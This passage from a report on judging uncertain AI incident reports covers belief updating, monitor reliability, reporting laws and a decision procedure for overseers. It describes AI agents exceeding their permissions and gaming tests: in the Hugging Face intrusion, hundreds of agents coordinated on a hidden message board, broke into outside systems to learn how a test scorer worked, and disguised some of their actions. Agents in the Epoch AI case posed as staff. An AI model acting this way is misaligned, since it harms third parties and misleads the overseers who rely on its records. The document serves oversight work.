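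That combination has the odd consequence that learning from the results makes them slightly less expected. The three-person calculation gives two positives and a negative a probability of 0.312 before Pearl's update and 0.308 after it. Jacobs reports that the respondents who mixed the methods did not seem concerned by this. The survey can't show how common the mixture is among specialists, because it drew 17 replies from about a hundred colleagues of one researcher.

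An overseer faces the same choice when two of three monitors report a breach. If each monitor watched a different agent, the probabilities of a breach are 0.5, 0.5 and 0.012, an average of 0.337. If independent monitors all watched one agent on the same occasion, the probability is 0.5. An overseer who is told only "two alerts from three monitors" can't tell which case applies.

### Judging support instead of probability

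In *The application of Dempster-Shafer theory demonstrated with justification provided by legal evidence*, Curley (2007) asked people to express support in the form Dempster-Shafer theory uses. Participants read one to three pieces of evidence about a hypothetical crime with seven suspects. They then divided their belief among sets of suspects, and could leave some uncommitted by assigning it to all seven. Curley found that participants distinguished the weight of evidence from the likelihood of guilt, and tended to direct their support towards individual suspects.

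Curley's participants differed in how they reacted to conflicting evidence. Suppose one piece of evidence gives suspect D 0.7 support and another gives suspect G 0.4. Dempster's rule gives D 0.583, G 0.167 and "don't know" 0.25. Yager's rule, which moves the conflicting 0.28 (0.7 × 0.4) to "don't know", gives D 0.42, G 0.12 and "don't know" 0.46. Most participants continued to support the suspects the evidence implicated, which is closer to Dempster's rule. A minority withdrew support and became less decisive, which is closer to Yager's. Two honest reviewers could therefore read the same pair of conflicting reports and write quite different summaries, and the more hesitant one would need more evidence before reaching a firm view.

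Not everyone finds this language natural. Curley reports that in an earlier study with Golden, nearly half the participants consistently gave the kind of answers the evidence called for, and later work with better training improved on that. The studies are evidence for Pearl's suggestion that people sometimes mean support when they give a number. They do not test whether thinking this way leads to better decisions. Their legal setting also encourages participants to ask what the evidence proves.

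### When someone withdraws a report

In one kind of experiment, people read a series of messages about a warehouse fire. An early message says that a storeroom contained cans of oil paint and gas cylinders, and a later correction says that the storeroom was empty. In an influential 1994 version, the psychologists Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert found that readers still used the paint and gas to explain other details of the fire, such as the thick smoke, even when they remembered the correction. Psychologists call this the continued influence effect.

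Continued reliance on a corrected report resembles the permanent certainty that hard conditioning produces, but a reader who accepts and can report that the storeroom was empty no longer gives probability 1 to the paint and gas having been there. Some people may really be permanently certain. *Updating false beliefs* (Olcaysoy Okten, 2023) examines "misplaced certainty", an unwarranted certainty that survives contrary evidence, as a distinct reason why false beliefs persist.

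Hollyn Johnson and Seifert also found that readers relied on the withdrawn claim less when the correction came with evidence of another cause, such as arson. Hard conditioning doesn't predict this, because no alternative explanation can lower a credence of 1. A better explanation of many readers' answers is that the correction leaves a gap in the story. When they are asked what caused the smoke, the paint and gas come to mind and fit.

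People can also give up a report but keep the conclusions they drew from it. In 1975 Lee Ross and colleagues asked students to tell genuine suicide notes from fake ones, and gave them false scores. The experimenters then told the students they had set the scores in advance, regardless of performance. Students who had received high scores still rated their own ability at the task higher than students who had received low scores rated theirs. The explanation undermined the scores, much as the engineer's discovery undermined the monitor's report in the last section. An overseer would make the same mistake as the students if they removed a breach from the record but left H at 0.8.

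Some continued influence is reasonable, however, because a withdrawal is also an uncertain report. Suppose a company withdraws 90 percent of false breach reports but also, to avoid embarrassment, 30 percent of true ones. A true report is then a third as likely to be withdrawn as a false one, so a withdrawal should lower credence in E from 0.5 to 0.25 and credence in H from 0.467 to 0.3, which is still above the original 0.2. Researchers who compare readers of a corrected story with readers who never saw the claim may count this caution as a mistake unless they also measure how much readers trust the correction.

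### From students to trained reviewers

None of these experiments tested trained reviewers on alerts about AI systems. Most participants were students or members of the public, working on invented problems with nothing at stake. The participants closest to professional reviewers were the 22 soldiers, who were new to their job and worked on abstract problems, and Jacobs's 17 colleagues, who knew a great deal about probability but weren't assessing incidents. Results from both groups suggest that training alone doesn't produce correct updating. It would be reasonable to expect overseers to discount a very poor source too little, and to combine several results without checking whether they concern one case or many.

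The sizes of the errors probably won't carry over to AI oversight. Experimenters usually told participants how reliable a source was or how likely an event was, while overseers often have to estimate both. Overseers also see many reports over months, so those who learn which incidents were real have a better chance to correct their habits than participants do in a laboratory session.

People at work could also err in a different direction from laboratory participants. Johnson notes that army analysts short of time often discarded low-quality or questionable reports. An overseer who had seen many false alarms might do the same, leaving the probability of H at 0.2 when the report should have raised it to 0.467. Laboratory participants have to answer every problem, so these experiments can't show how often a busy reviewer would close a report without reading it.

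## What AI incident reports establish

In most of those experiments, someone told the participants how reliable a source was. Readers of a real incident report have to judge the source's reliability from who wrote the report and what the writer could see.

### Who reports incidents, and what they can see

By late 2026, model developers, affected organisations, government evaluators, outside researchers and the press had reported incidents involving AI agents.

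A developer usually sees the most of an incident, because it has records of what its agents did and often of the reasoning they wrote down. It may still not know what happened on other people's computers. An organisation whose systems an agent has entered can study the agent's actions in its own logs, but it may not know which model was behind them or what instructions the model had.

Government evaluators that test companies' models sometimes have incidents of their own. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that on 28 July 2026 its security team noticed unusual data transfers during a routine cyber evaluation. AISI had run one challenge 122 times across several models, and in 10 of those runs an agent had taken unsanctioned action on the internet against real people or organisations. Because AISI ran the test itself, it knew how many runs had passed without such an action. But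 it was also reporting a failure of its own containment, so readers have reason to want an outside check.

Outside researchers depend on the access a company grants them, and journalists and incident databases mostly depend on what others have published. The AI Incident Database's *AI agent systems* page lists 34 reports of an espionage campaign in which Chinese state-linked hackers allegedly used a model made by Anthropic. Anthropic identified the campaign, so the database's editors write "reportedly" and "allegedly". Unless some of the outlets investigated the campaign themselves, all 34 reports have the same source, Anthropic.

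Such caution can be lost when a report is retold. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, runs an incident monitor that uses AI to summarise press coverage. The summary in the OECD's *OpenAI Rogue AI Agent Hacks Hugging Face and Modal Labs Customer* (2026) states the attribution as fact and reports that the incident was "described as unprecedented", without mentioning that this description came from OpenAI.

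### The Hugging Face intrusion, by date

Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, announced an intrusion into its internal systems in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July 2026. The company was certain that the intrusion had happened and that an autonomous AI agent system had driven it "end to end", but it was still assessing whether the intruder had reached customer data.

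The company gave a weaker reassurance about public models than about its published software. It had "found no evidence" of tampering with the models, but it had checked the software and verified that it was clean. In Dempster-Shafer terms, the first statement puts belief in tampering with the models at 0, while the second gives positive support to the absence of tampering with the software.

Hugging Face based its account on its own log of more than 17,000 actions, which it analysed with an AI model's help. The log did not show which model was behind the attack. The company suggested that it was either a commercial model whose safeguards someone had bypassed or a freely downloadable model without restrictions. Both suggestions assumed a hostile attacker, but the agents came from a developer's internal test. A reader who had divided all their credence between the two suggestions would therefore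 have given the true explanation zero credence.

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether the breach had affected its data. OpenAI later described the next three days in a technical report. On 19 July, a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity in OpenAI's research systems, but nothing yet suggested a link with Hugging Face. On 20 July, OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files that its agents had stored, and warned Hugging Face. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack. During its own investigation, it had also come across the address of an OpenAI server and an outside account that OpenAI's agents had used.

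OpenAI treated the matching credentials only as a sign that the two companies might be investigating the same incident. That was sensible, because two intruders can steal the same credentials. The matching server address is much harder to explain if OpenAI's agents weren't involved. These matches are the best independent evidence in the case, since Hugging Face's records held those details before either company suspected a connection.

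In the technical report, OpenAI says it concluded on 20 July that its agents were "likely" responsible. OpenAI (2026) was firmer in public by the next day, announcing that "we now know" its models had driven the incident, although it called its findings preliminary. In the same post, it wrote that the models had been trying to get the solutions to a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym and that "all evidence suggests" they were "hyperfocused" on it. OpenAI inferred this motive from its own records alone, whereas the finding that its models were responsible also rested on a second company's records.

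OpenAI published its technical report on 26 August, alongside an investigation by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimated that about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. It also revised the explanation of their motive. The agents already had a way to produce the answers, but many believed that an automated scorer would check how they had obtained them. METR concluded that the attack "seemed primarily motivated" by a wish to learn how the scorer worked.

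The writer of the technology newsletter Platformer then told readers that he had been repeating an error about the attack's motive ever since it happened, based on the information he had at the time. Many accounts that looked independent contained the same error because they came from the same source.

| Claim | Who made it first | How firmly | Whose records support it |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI agent system broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face, 16 July | As a fact | Hugging Face's and, later, OpenAI's |
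| OpenAI's agents did it | OpenAI, 20 and 21 July | "Likely", then "we now know" | Both companies' |
| They wanted the test's solutions | OpenAI, 21 July | "All evidence suggests" | OpenAI's |
| They mainly wanted to understand the scorer | METR and Redwood, 26 August | "Seemed primarily" | OpenAI's |
| About 700 agents took part | METR and Redwood, 26 August | As an estimate | OpenAI's |

### How independent was the investigation?

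METR and Redwood reached their own conclusions but relied on OpenAI's data. Two METR staff members and one from Redwood spent six days at OpenAI's offices and worked mainly from the messages and about 1,300 transcripts. OpenAI set the dates they could examine and could remove non-public information from what they published. METR reported that, apart from removals noted in the text, OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000.

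The two reports of 26 August are therefore like two monitors reading one log. Such monitors can be wrong together, as the section on unreliable sources showed. OpenAI also drew on METR's findings for its report. METR didn't see OpenAI's report before publication, and checking its claims was outside the agreed scope. Agreement between the reports about the agents' behaviour shows that two teams read the same records in the same way. That guards against a careless or self-serving reading, but not against missing or false records.

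Some of the records were false. METR found that agents had researched ways to disguise their actions, and that about 7 percent of the transcripts it evaluated contained small passages where an agent had succeeded in doing so. There was so much material that the investigators had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents they called "often-unreliable". More access corrected some mistakes. The investigators first thought "PHASEONE", a term that kept appearing in the messages, was a stage in a project, but on their third visit they learned that it was an agent's name.

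Readers could overestimate what METR's investigation covered. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* had warned beforehand that the review would be brief, follow a set list of questions, and not look for root causes. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had asked for a review of 7 to 13 July only. METR said the agreed period began on 26 June, but nearly all the transcripts it reviewed came from 7 July or later.

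The change of motive also affects H, the claim about what the incident implies about the model. In July, OpenAI described models going to extremes for a narrow testing goal. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), which OpenAI published with the technical report, describes actions "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". A model that steals answers and a model that studies how to mislead its examiners have both exceeded their permissions, but the second gives an overseer an extra reason to distrust the model's records, including those that explain its motive.

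### Trajectory Labs and Epoch AI

After another incident, in October 2026, the company running the AI agents and the organisation they targeted both gave accounts almost at once. Trajectory Labs, an AI safety company, was testing whether agents would misbehave when given an impossible task. It asked them to find the official answers to mathematics problems that didn't exist and repeatedly told them never to give up. The problems supposedly belonged to FrontierMath, a benchmark run by the research organisation Epoch AI. On 20 October, about 40 agents began probing Epoch's real website.

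TecnoAndroid's *Gemini* relays both accounts. Epoch noticed the traffic and opened a channel for the agents to write to its staff. Over three hours, Epoch received 487 messages, some from agents posing as its employees, and 36,411 requests to a decoy it had set up. Trajectory separately discovered the activity by reading the agents' transcripts and told Epoch the next morning.

Two organisations found in different records that agents probed the site, so this claim is about as well supported as such a claim can be. Other claims have only one source each. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* states that the agents accessed no private data, which Epoch can judge from its own servers. Only Trajectory reports that the agents ran on Google's Gemini 4 Argon model, and Epoch did not verify this, as Geekweek's *Niewinny asystent?* also notes. Trajectory chose the model, so it is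 unlikely to be wrong, but Epoch's report adds no support for the claim.

Journalists sometimes missed these distinctions. Tom's Hardware titled its French article *Google perd le contrôle de ses IA Gemini* ("Google loses control of its Gemini AIs"), although Trajectory ran the test. The article itself is more careful, and reports Trajectory's admission that it did not get Epoch's permission beforehand. Such an admission is good evidence, because a company has little reason to make it unless it is true.

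Even a confirmed breach can be weaker evidence about the model than it seems. In the running example, a badly behaved model is 16 times as likely as a well-behaved one to open forbidden files. But instructions never to stop, combined with an impossible task, may lead well-behaved models to break the rules too. Suppose that under this pressure a badly behaved model breaks the rules with probability 0.8 and a well-behaved one with probability 0.2. The likelihood ratio is then 4, and a confirmed breach raises credence in H from 0.2 to 0.5 instead of 0.8.

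From 26 October, Epoch took part in further experiments, knowing that the agents would have internet access. Trajectory suspended its tests on 2 November. Epoch counts three events in October, but they all came from one series of tests, and Epoch consented to the last one. Treating them as three independent breaches would overstate the evidence about the model.

### Incidents that nobody reports

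Overseers learn about incidents only if someone notices them and decides to report them. The Centre for the Governance of AI, a policy research organisation, argues that current laws do not reliably ensure this. Its *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, published in September 2026, points out that the public learned of recent incidents only through independent research and disclosures by AI firms, breached companies and government evaluators.

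Several incidents came to light because the Hugging Face case prompted organisations to look for them. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic Investigate Tens Of Thousands Of AI Incidents*, Anthropic began a review in response and found three cases in which its own models had gained unauthorised access to real systems. The programmer and blogger Willison (2026) quotes the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, as saying it investigated its own sites and found unauthorised activity by OpenAI's agents. Before those searches, outsiders had no reports from either organisation, the same as if nothing had happened.

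Information can also fail to reach the people who need it within a company. OpenAI's technical report shows that its agents were using a message board in May, and that an internal team noticed around the end of that month. On 27 June, responders traced a security alert to agents in an ExploitGym evaluation and advised that the run could continue. In early July, the leaders responsible for incident response still didn't understand the significance of the message board. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have led to a faster response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company "missed and failed to act on" several warnings.

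Company filings may be an even weaker guide to what has happened. Companies write them for investors and may leave out an incident because it is too small to affect their finances, without trying to conceal it. Suppose companies disclose only 2 percent of breaches in their filings and never report one that didn't happen. If an overseer gives a breach a probability of 0.1, a filing that mentions no breach should lower that probability only to about 0.098. The overseer should therefore not take such a filing to show that no breach occurred.

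The order in which companies disclose incidents can also bias estimates of how serious they are. *What Also Happened*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes a notice from OpenAI saying that it had alerted dozens of third parties and was starting with cases where its models might have bypassed security controls or disrupted a service, or where their misaligned behaviour had harmed someone else's website. Starting with the worst cases is a good way to protect the people affected, but anyone who treats the first disclosures as typical will overestimate how serious the average incident is.

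OpenAI published those cases as anonymised summaries, which makes double counting likely. If a website owner reports a visit by OpenAI's agents, a reader may be unable to tell whether OpenAI has already described that visit.

### Counts without opportunities

Suppose reports of AI incidents double in a year. *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance* (Santoro, 2026) lists four possible reasons: systems are failing more often, people are reporting more of the failures, detection has improved, or twice as many systems are in use. To tell these apart, we need a denominator, the number of occasions on which an incident could have happened. Regulators can count crashes per million miles for self-driving cars, but nobody collects the equivalent for most other uses of AI.

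Asianet Newsable, relaying a report by Axios, said that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of incidents and that AI companies can conduct hundreds of thousands of runs. Even if those runs were the right denominator, the rate of investigated incidents could be anywhere from about 2 percent (20,000 of 900,000) to 45 percent (90,000 of 200,000).

A good denominator also has to count the right thing. Santoro shows how hard this is in medicine, where one could count every output of an AI system, every decision in which a clinician responds to its advice, or every patient whose care involves it, and the same harms would give a different rate each time. The Hugging Face attack raises a similar problem. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in those experiments, so the 700 or so that joined the attack were a few percent at most, but they were about 58 percent of the 1,200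 that took part in the message board. Most of the others may never have found the board, and an agent that never had the chance to join gives little evidence of restraint. But agents usually found the board because they were looking for a way to cheat, often on impossible tasks, so 58 percent would be too high for agents in general.

AISI's figures are more useful because they include the uneventful runs. Ten of the 122 runs went wrong, or 8.2 percent. AISI counted 19 separate actions in those ten runs, but dividing 19 by 122 would give the average number of such actions per run, not the chance that a run goes wrong. The rate may also differ widely between models. If one model accounted for 30 of the runs and all ten of the bad ones, its rate would be 33 percent and the others' would be zero.

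Anthropic reports that its Opus 5.5 model tried to escape its restricted test environment in 1.5 percent of runs in adversarial tests where it could complete the task only by escaping. The rate is probably lower in ordinary work, but these tests can't show how much lower.

The running example depends on two rates of this kind, one for badly behaved models and one for well-behaved ones. A list of past incidents doesn't provide either rate, however long the list is.

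### When the law requires a report

A company often has to decide whether to report an incident before it is sure what happened. Laws differ in how confident the company must be, though they express this in words rather than as a number.

| Law | What starts the duty | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | A causal link between the AI system and a serious incident, or the "reasonable likelihood" of one; if someone has died, a suspected link | 15 days after becoming aware of the incident; 10 if someone has died |
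| California's SB 53 | "Discovering" a critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025 | Learning of a safety incident, or of facts that support a "reasonable belief" that one has occurred | 72 hours |

New York has since amended its act. The EU's article requires the least confidence for the worst harm. This makes sense because missing a report about a death is worse than filing a mistaken one. The article also lets a company send an incomplete report first and complete it later.

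An overseer with a credence of 0.5 in a breach could reasonably say that a breach was likely enough to meet a "reasonable likelihood" standard, but would hardly claim to have discovered one. A duty that begins when a company discovers a breach also gives the company less reason to investigate. Under New York's 2025 wording, a company that has enough facts to support a reasonable belief can't postpone its duty by declining to draw the conclusion.

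In the running example, the overseer knows which agent the report is about but doubts whether the breach happened. Under Article 73 of the EU AI Act, the incident has happened and the doubt is about whether an AI system caused it. OpenAI was in that position between 16 and 20 July, when everyone knew of the intrusion but nobody had connected it to OpenAI's agents.

According to GovAI, California officials said that the Hugging Face incident did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. The likely explanation is the severity that SB 53 requires, not any doubt about what happened. The law recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

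- unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, that results in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines in terms of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model's use of deception to defeat its developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

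None of the accounts of the Hugging Face intrusion describes deaths, injuries or damage on that scale. The deception clause comes closest to applying, because METR found that agents had disguised some of their actions. But the clause excludes evaluations designed to elicit such behaviour, and officials would also have to judge how much the risk had increased. METR published its finding more than five weeks after OpenAI linked its agents to the attack, so a regulator applying the clause in July could not have relied on that finding.

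GovAI reports that OpenAI did notify EU authorities. Article 73 of the AI Act covers high-risk systems on the EU market, and an internal research model may not be one. But the Act separately requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents. GovAI objects that the EU doesn't require an independent investigation afterwards, or require developers to routinely share what they learn.

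GovAI recommends that governments extend mandatory reporting to near misses and to incidents during training, evaluation and internal use, which would cover cases like Hugging Face's. It also proposes more reliable identification of agents and rules on which data developers must preserve. Both would help with the problems investigators faced in July and August. It also calls for independent investigations of sufficiently serious cases, for plans to fix the failures, and for checks that developers carry out those plans.

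Companies may respond to wider reporting duties by looking less closely or writing more guardedly, so GovAI suggests trial arrangements that protect developers who report early and candidly. METR's experience supports the concern. Its investigators acknowledged that worry about discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders in had influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions, though they stood by their conclusions. But GovAI's seven headline recommendations don't include reporting the number of runs in which nothing went wrong, so a regulator that adopted them all might receive many more reports and still be unable to calculate how often agents exceed their permissions.

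## A procedure for overseers

An overseer has to act on a report before anyone has collected those counts. Rough estimates are enough to start with, as long as the overseer writes them down and keeps the report, the event and the wider claim distinct. The procedure has eight steps, and the right-hand column shows each one for the running example.

| Step | Entry in the record |
|---|---|
| 1. Record the report as a report | The file monitor sent an alert at 14:02, worded "agent opened files outside its permissions" |
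| 2. State the prior credence in the event | 0.1, and plausibly anything from 0.03 to 0.2 |
| 3. Estimate how often such a source would file | 0.9 if the event happened, 0.1 if it didn't; an unsound monitor would file half the time in either case |
| 4. Trace shared origins | One monitor; a colleague's message forwards the same alert and adds nothing |
| 5. Update the event and the source together | E 0.5; source sound 0.444 |
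| 6. Carry the result to the wider claim | H 0.467 |
| 7. Treat the event as settled only after a named check | Not settled; an engineer will read the storage server's own log |
| 8. Keep what a retraction would need | If the monitor proves unsound, E returns to 0.1 and H to 0.2; the duty manager has seen the current figures |

### Filling in the record

The first entry quotes the message and names its sender. It does not state "The agent opened forbidden files" as a finding, because nobody has established that yet. An agent's own account of its actions goes in the record in the same form. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, the co-founder of the security company Mitiga advises treating such an account as "just a claim, not evidence". But a claim is evidence, though often weak. If the agent would deny a breach whether or not it had happened,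 its denial should not change the overseer's estimate of how likely the breach is.

The overseer has to define the event before giving it a prior, and a recent official definition shows why this takes care. On 16 October 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test highly capable AI agents. It issued them jointly with two other agencies, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the agencies define a "control incident" as significant uninstructed actions by an agent that compromise its operator's controls. An action is uninstructed only if neither the operator nor an attacker directed it.

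Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, describes a case that seems to fit the agencies' definition of a control incident. Anthropic was testing whether a model could fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website, and over two months of testing it submitted 20 incomplete visa applications without being told to. If someone had used instructions hidden in a web page to make an agent do the same thing, the agent would still have exceeded its permissions, but the agencies would not call that a control incident. An overseer using that definition therefore needs separate credences for a breach that someone directed and one that nobody directed, since the first is weaker evidence about the model's own tendencies.

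It is best to write down the prior before reading the report's details. Otherwise the details can be counted twice, first in the prior and then in the update.

To estimate the filing rates, the overseer can ask how many of 100 real breaches this source would report and how many alerts it would send on 100 uneventful occasions. The agencies recommend attacking one's own monitors to find their weaknesses, which would help estimate the first number. They also recommend canaries, decoys that reveal when an agent goes outside its intended bounds. A canary that misses most breaches can still provide very strong evidence when it goes off. If it goes off in 30 percent of breaches and on 1 in 1,000 other occasions, its alert has a ratio of 300 to 1 and raises credence in E from 0.1 to 0.97.

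Tracing origins means asking each person or program what they observed directly. *Quantitative Information Evaluation* notes that military guidance on grading reports does too little to account for relations between sources reporting the same information. The agencies advise having humans verify key facts and cross-checking those facts with models from outside the original model's family. This partly addresses the problem, because two closely related models may misread a log in the same way.

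A named check specifies who looked, which record they looked at and what they would have expected to see if nothing had happened. The best records are usually ones the agent couldn't alter, such as the log of the system it entered. Even with such a record, the overseer should write "settled by the server log" beside a credence of about 0.99, so that later evidence can still lower it.

The agencies recommend tamper-resistant, time-stamped logs so investigators can reconstruct what an agent did. An overseer also needs a record of their own reasoning. If an engineer finds that the monitor was disconnected, someone has to remove its alert, recalculate E and H, and tell everyone who acted on the old figures. The experiments on false feedback showed that people who withdraw a report easily forget to withdraw the conclusions they drew from it.

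### When to check and when to pause

Suppose that pausing the agent costs 2 units, ignoring a real incident costs 10, and a quick check that is never wrong costs 0.5. An overseer who checks first will pause the agent only if the incident turns out to be real. If p is their credence in the event, the expected costs are:

ignore = 10 × p

pause = 2

check first = 0.5 + 2 × p

At a credence of 0.5, the expected loss is 5 for ignoring the report, 2 for pausing and 1.5 for checking first. Checking has the lowest expected loss for any credence between 0.0625 and 0.75. Below that range the overseer should leave the agent running, and above it they should pause it without checking.

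The same report can therefore lead to different actions, depending on how the overseer reads it.

| How the overseer reads the report | Credence in E | Ignore | Pause | Check first | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditioning on R | 0.5 | 5 | 2 | 1.5 | Check |
| Dempster's rule with the prior | 0.357 | 3.57 | 2 | 1.21 | Check |
| Dempster-Shafer belief used as a probability | 0.8 | 8 | 2 | 2.1 | Pause |
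| 90 percent accuracy misread as a credence | 0.9 | 9 | 2 | 2.3 | Pause |
| Hard conditioning on E | 1 | 10 | 2 | 2.5 | Pause |

Over 1,000 occasions, the source makes 180 reports. Pausing the agent after every report leads to a total loss of 360 units, compared with 270 if the overseer checks each report first. Half the pauses would stop an agent that had done nothing wrong. An overseer who pauses and never checks learns nothing about how often the source is right, so the next report will be just as hard to judge. If the 0.9 were a colleague's considered credence after reading the logs, pausing at once would be correct.

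A perfect check is most useful at a credence of 0.2, where ignoring and pausing have the same expected loss. It reduces that loss by 1.6 units there and by 1 unit at a credence of 0.5, not counting the loss from running the check. Real checks make mistakes, so they save less. At a credence of 0.5, a check that is wrong 10 percent of the time in either direction saves 0.5 units. Running it adds 0.5 units, so the overseer does equally well by pausing without checking.

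Running the agent again may not help the overseer decide what to do. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*, a NIST workshop found that AI incidents can be difficult to reproduce because a system may produce different outputs under similar conditions. Suppose a rerun would repeat a real breach 40 percent of the time and would never produce one if none had occurred. A rerun without a breach lowers credence in the original breach from 0.5 to 0.375. If no better check is available, the overseer should still pause, because ignoring the report would carry an expected loss of 3.75. They would also pause if the rerun repeated the breach, so the result can't affect the decision.

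Checks also take time. If a real incident does 1 unit of extra damage during the check, the expected loss from checking first is 0.5 + 3 × p. At a credence of 0.5 this equals 2, the same as the loss from pausing. At any higher credence pausing has the lower expected loss, so the overseer should pause without waiting for confirmation. For a more serious incident that would do 100 units of damage if ignored and 10 during the check, the overseer should pause once credence passes 0.125.

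The overseer can often pause the agent just for the duration of the check. Suppose this short pause causes a loss of 0.3 if the report is false, and becomes the start of the full pause if the report is true. At a credence of 0.5, the expected loss is 0.5 + 0.15 + 1 = 1.65, which is less than the 2 units for either pausing indefinitely or leaving the agent running during the check.

An overseer may need to act without any report. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* notes that the agencies recommend shutdown policies for monitor outages and tampering as well as for unintended activity. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the US government's current term for AI.) If the monitor is working, its silence lowers credence in a breach from 0.1 to 0.012, which is low enough to ignore. If the monitor is broken, credence stays at 0.1, and even the original quick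 check is worth doing. Credence should be higher still if someone has tampered with the monitor.

### How far a pause should reach

The agencies also recommend pausing agents similar to the one involved. But Japan's AI Safety Institute warns that an organisation may suspend too much of its system if it can't tell how far an incident extends.

The overseer can use its credence in H to decide how to treat other agents running the same model. After the report, that credence is 0.467, so another such agent has a 0.2 probability of a breach on a comparable occasion, up from 0.1. With the original costs, checking that agent has an expected cost of 0.9, compared with 2 for either ignoring or pausing it. If the agent has a similar but independent monitor that has not reported a breach, the probability falls to 0.027 and the overseer can leave the agent alone. Even confirming the first breach would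 raise that probability only to 0.051.

A wider pause makes more sense when agents can communicate, as in the Hugging Face attack, because one agent's breach may help the others. It also makes sense when there are too many agents to check quickly. After a confirmed breach, an unmonitored agent running the same model has a 0.325 probability of a breach. Ignoring it has an expected loss of 3.25, so the overseer should pause it if they can't check it.

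### The grades that analysts and doctors use

Intelligence services have graded uncertain reports since the 1940s. *A Dynamic Logic for Information Evaluation in Intelligence* (Icard, 2024) describes the Admiralty System, which grades each message with a letter for its source and a number for its content.

| Source | Content |
|---|---|
| A: completely reliable | 1: confirmed by other independent sources |
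| B: usually reliable | 2: probably true |
| C: fairly reliable | 3: possibly true |
| D: not usually reliable | 4: doubtfully true |
| E: unreliable | 5: improbable |
| F: cannot be judged | 6: cannot be judged |

The two grades separate the source from the event, as the overseer's record does. The F grade is also useful for a newly installed monitor. Guidance reproduced in *Confidence Assertions in Cyber-Security for an Information-Sharing Environment* (2021) explains that F means a source has no reporting history, not necessarily that it can't be trusted.

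A letter grade can't replace the two filing rates, however. Grade B requires, among other things, a history of valid information most of the time. The source in the running example meets that criterion because 90 percent of its messages are correct, but half of its alarms are false.

NATO guidance also tells officers to judge the source and the content independently. That advice fails once a message has arrived, because an improbable message should lower trust in its source.

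In practice, officers rarely give the two grades independently. Icard describes a 1968 study of 695 ratings that US Army intelligence officers gave during field exercises. The letter and number matched in 87 percent of the ratings, as in A1, B2 or C3, and 75 percent of all the ratings were B2. The officers never used 21 of the 36 combinations. Their content grades differed from the instructor's solution about 49 percent of the time and their source grades about 15 percent of the time. If three reports in four carry the same grade, an overseer learns little from it about which to check first.

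The words are vague too. When researchers asked officers what probability "probable" meant, the answers ran from 0.10 to 0.99, and for "improbable" from 0 to 0.70. With the costs above, someone who thinks "probable" means 0.10 would check a report, while someone who thinks it means 0.99 would pause the agent at once.

Kelly, Budescu and colleagues (2025) studied how 74 intelligence analysts and 175 non-experts interpreted these grades. Both groups rated information more highly when either grade was better, and they responded similarly overall. Participants saw the grades without the reports they described, so the results may not apply to analysts working on real cases.

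Icard responds by starting with the credibility of the content and then adjusting it for the reliability of the source. The overseer similarly starts with a prior for the event and adjusts it for the strength of the report.

Drug regulators, by contrast, usually know that a patient fell ill and have to judge whether a medicine caused it. The World Health Organization-Uppsala Monitoring Centre (WHO-UMC) system sorts suspected reactions into certain, probable, possible and unlikely. Two more categories cover reports that need further information and reports that nobody can assess. To count as certain, a reaction must follow the dose after a plausible interval, have no other likely explanation, and respond as expected when the patient stops taking the drug.

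These conditions are a good model for a named check, because reviewers know in advance what evidence they need. The categories would also suit cases where harm clearly occurred and the only doubt is whether an AI system caused it. But "possible" covers any case where both the drug and something else could plausibly be responsible, whether the chance that it was the drug is 10 percent or 60. Specialists can disagree about a case's category, as intelligence officers do about grades. Neither scale accounts for the consequences of being wrong, so an overseer would still need a separate rule for deciding when to act.

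### Can anyone defend these numbers?

A fair objection is that most of the numbers in the record are guesses, because the overseer rarely knows the prior or the filing rates. A calculation can make these guesses look like measurements.

The best reply is to test how far the guesses can change before the decision changes. With the original costs and a report whose likelihood ratio is 9 to 1, checking remains the best choice for any prior from about 0.007 to 0.25. With a prior of 0.1, it remains the best choice for any likelihood ratio from 0.6 to 27. Two overseers could therefore disagree about the prior by a factor of 30 and still both order a check. If their estimates lead to different actions, they at least know which estimate to investigate.

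The costs deserve as much scrutiny as the probabilities. Someone senior should set them before an incident, so that a reviewer on a night shift doesn't have to decide how much an hour of downtime costs.

Writing "0.467" suggests more knowledge than the overseer has. A range is more honest and often sufficient. In the example record, priors from 0.03 to 0.2 give a credence in E of 0.22 to 0.69 after the report, and checking is the best action across that range. Sometimes a range includes the threshold between two actions. If the overseer has no idea how an unsound source behaves, credence in E could be anything from 0.357 to 1. The loss from checking first would then be at most 0.5 more than from the best choice, while the loss from pausing at once could be 0.79 more, which is a reason to check.

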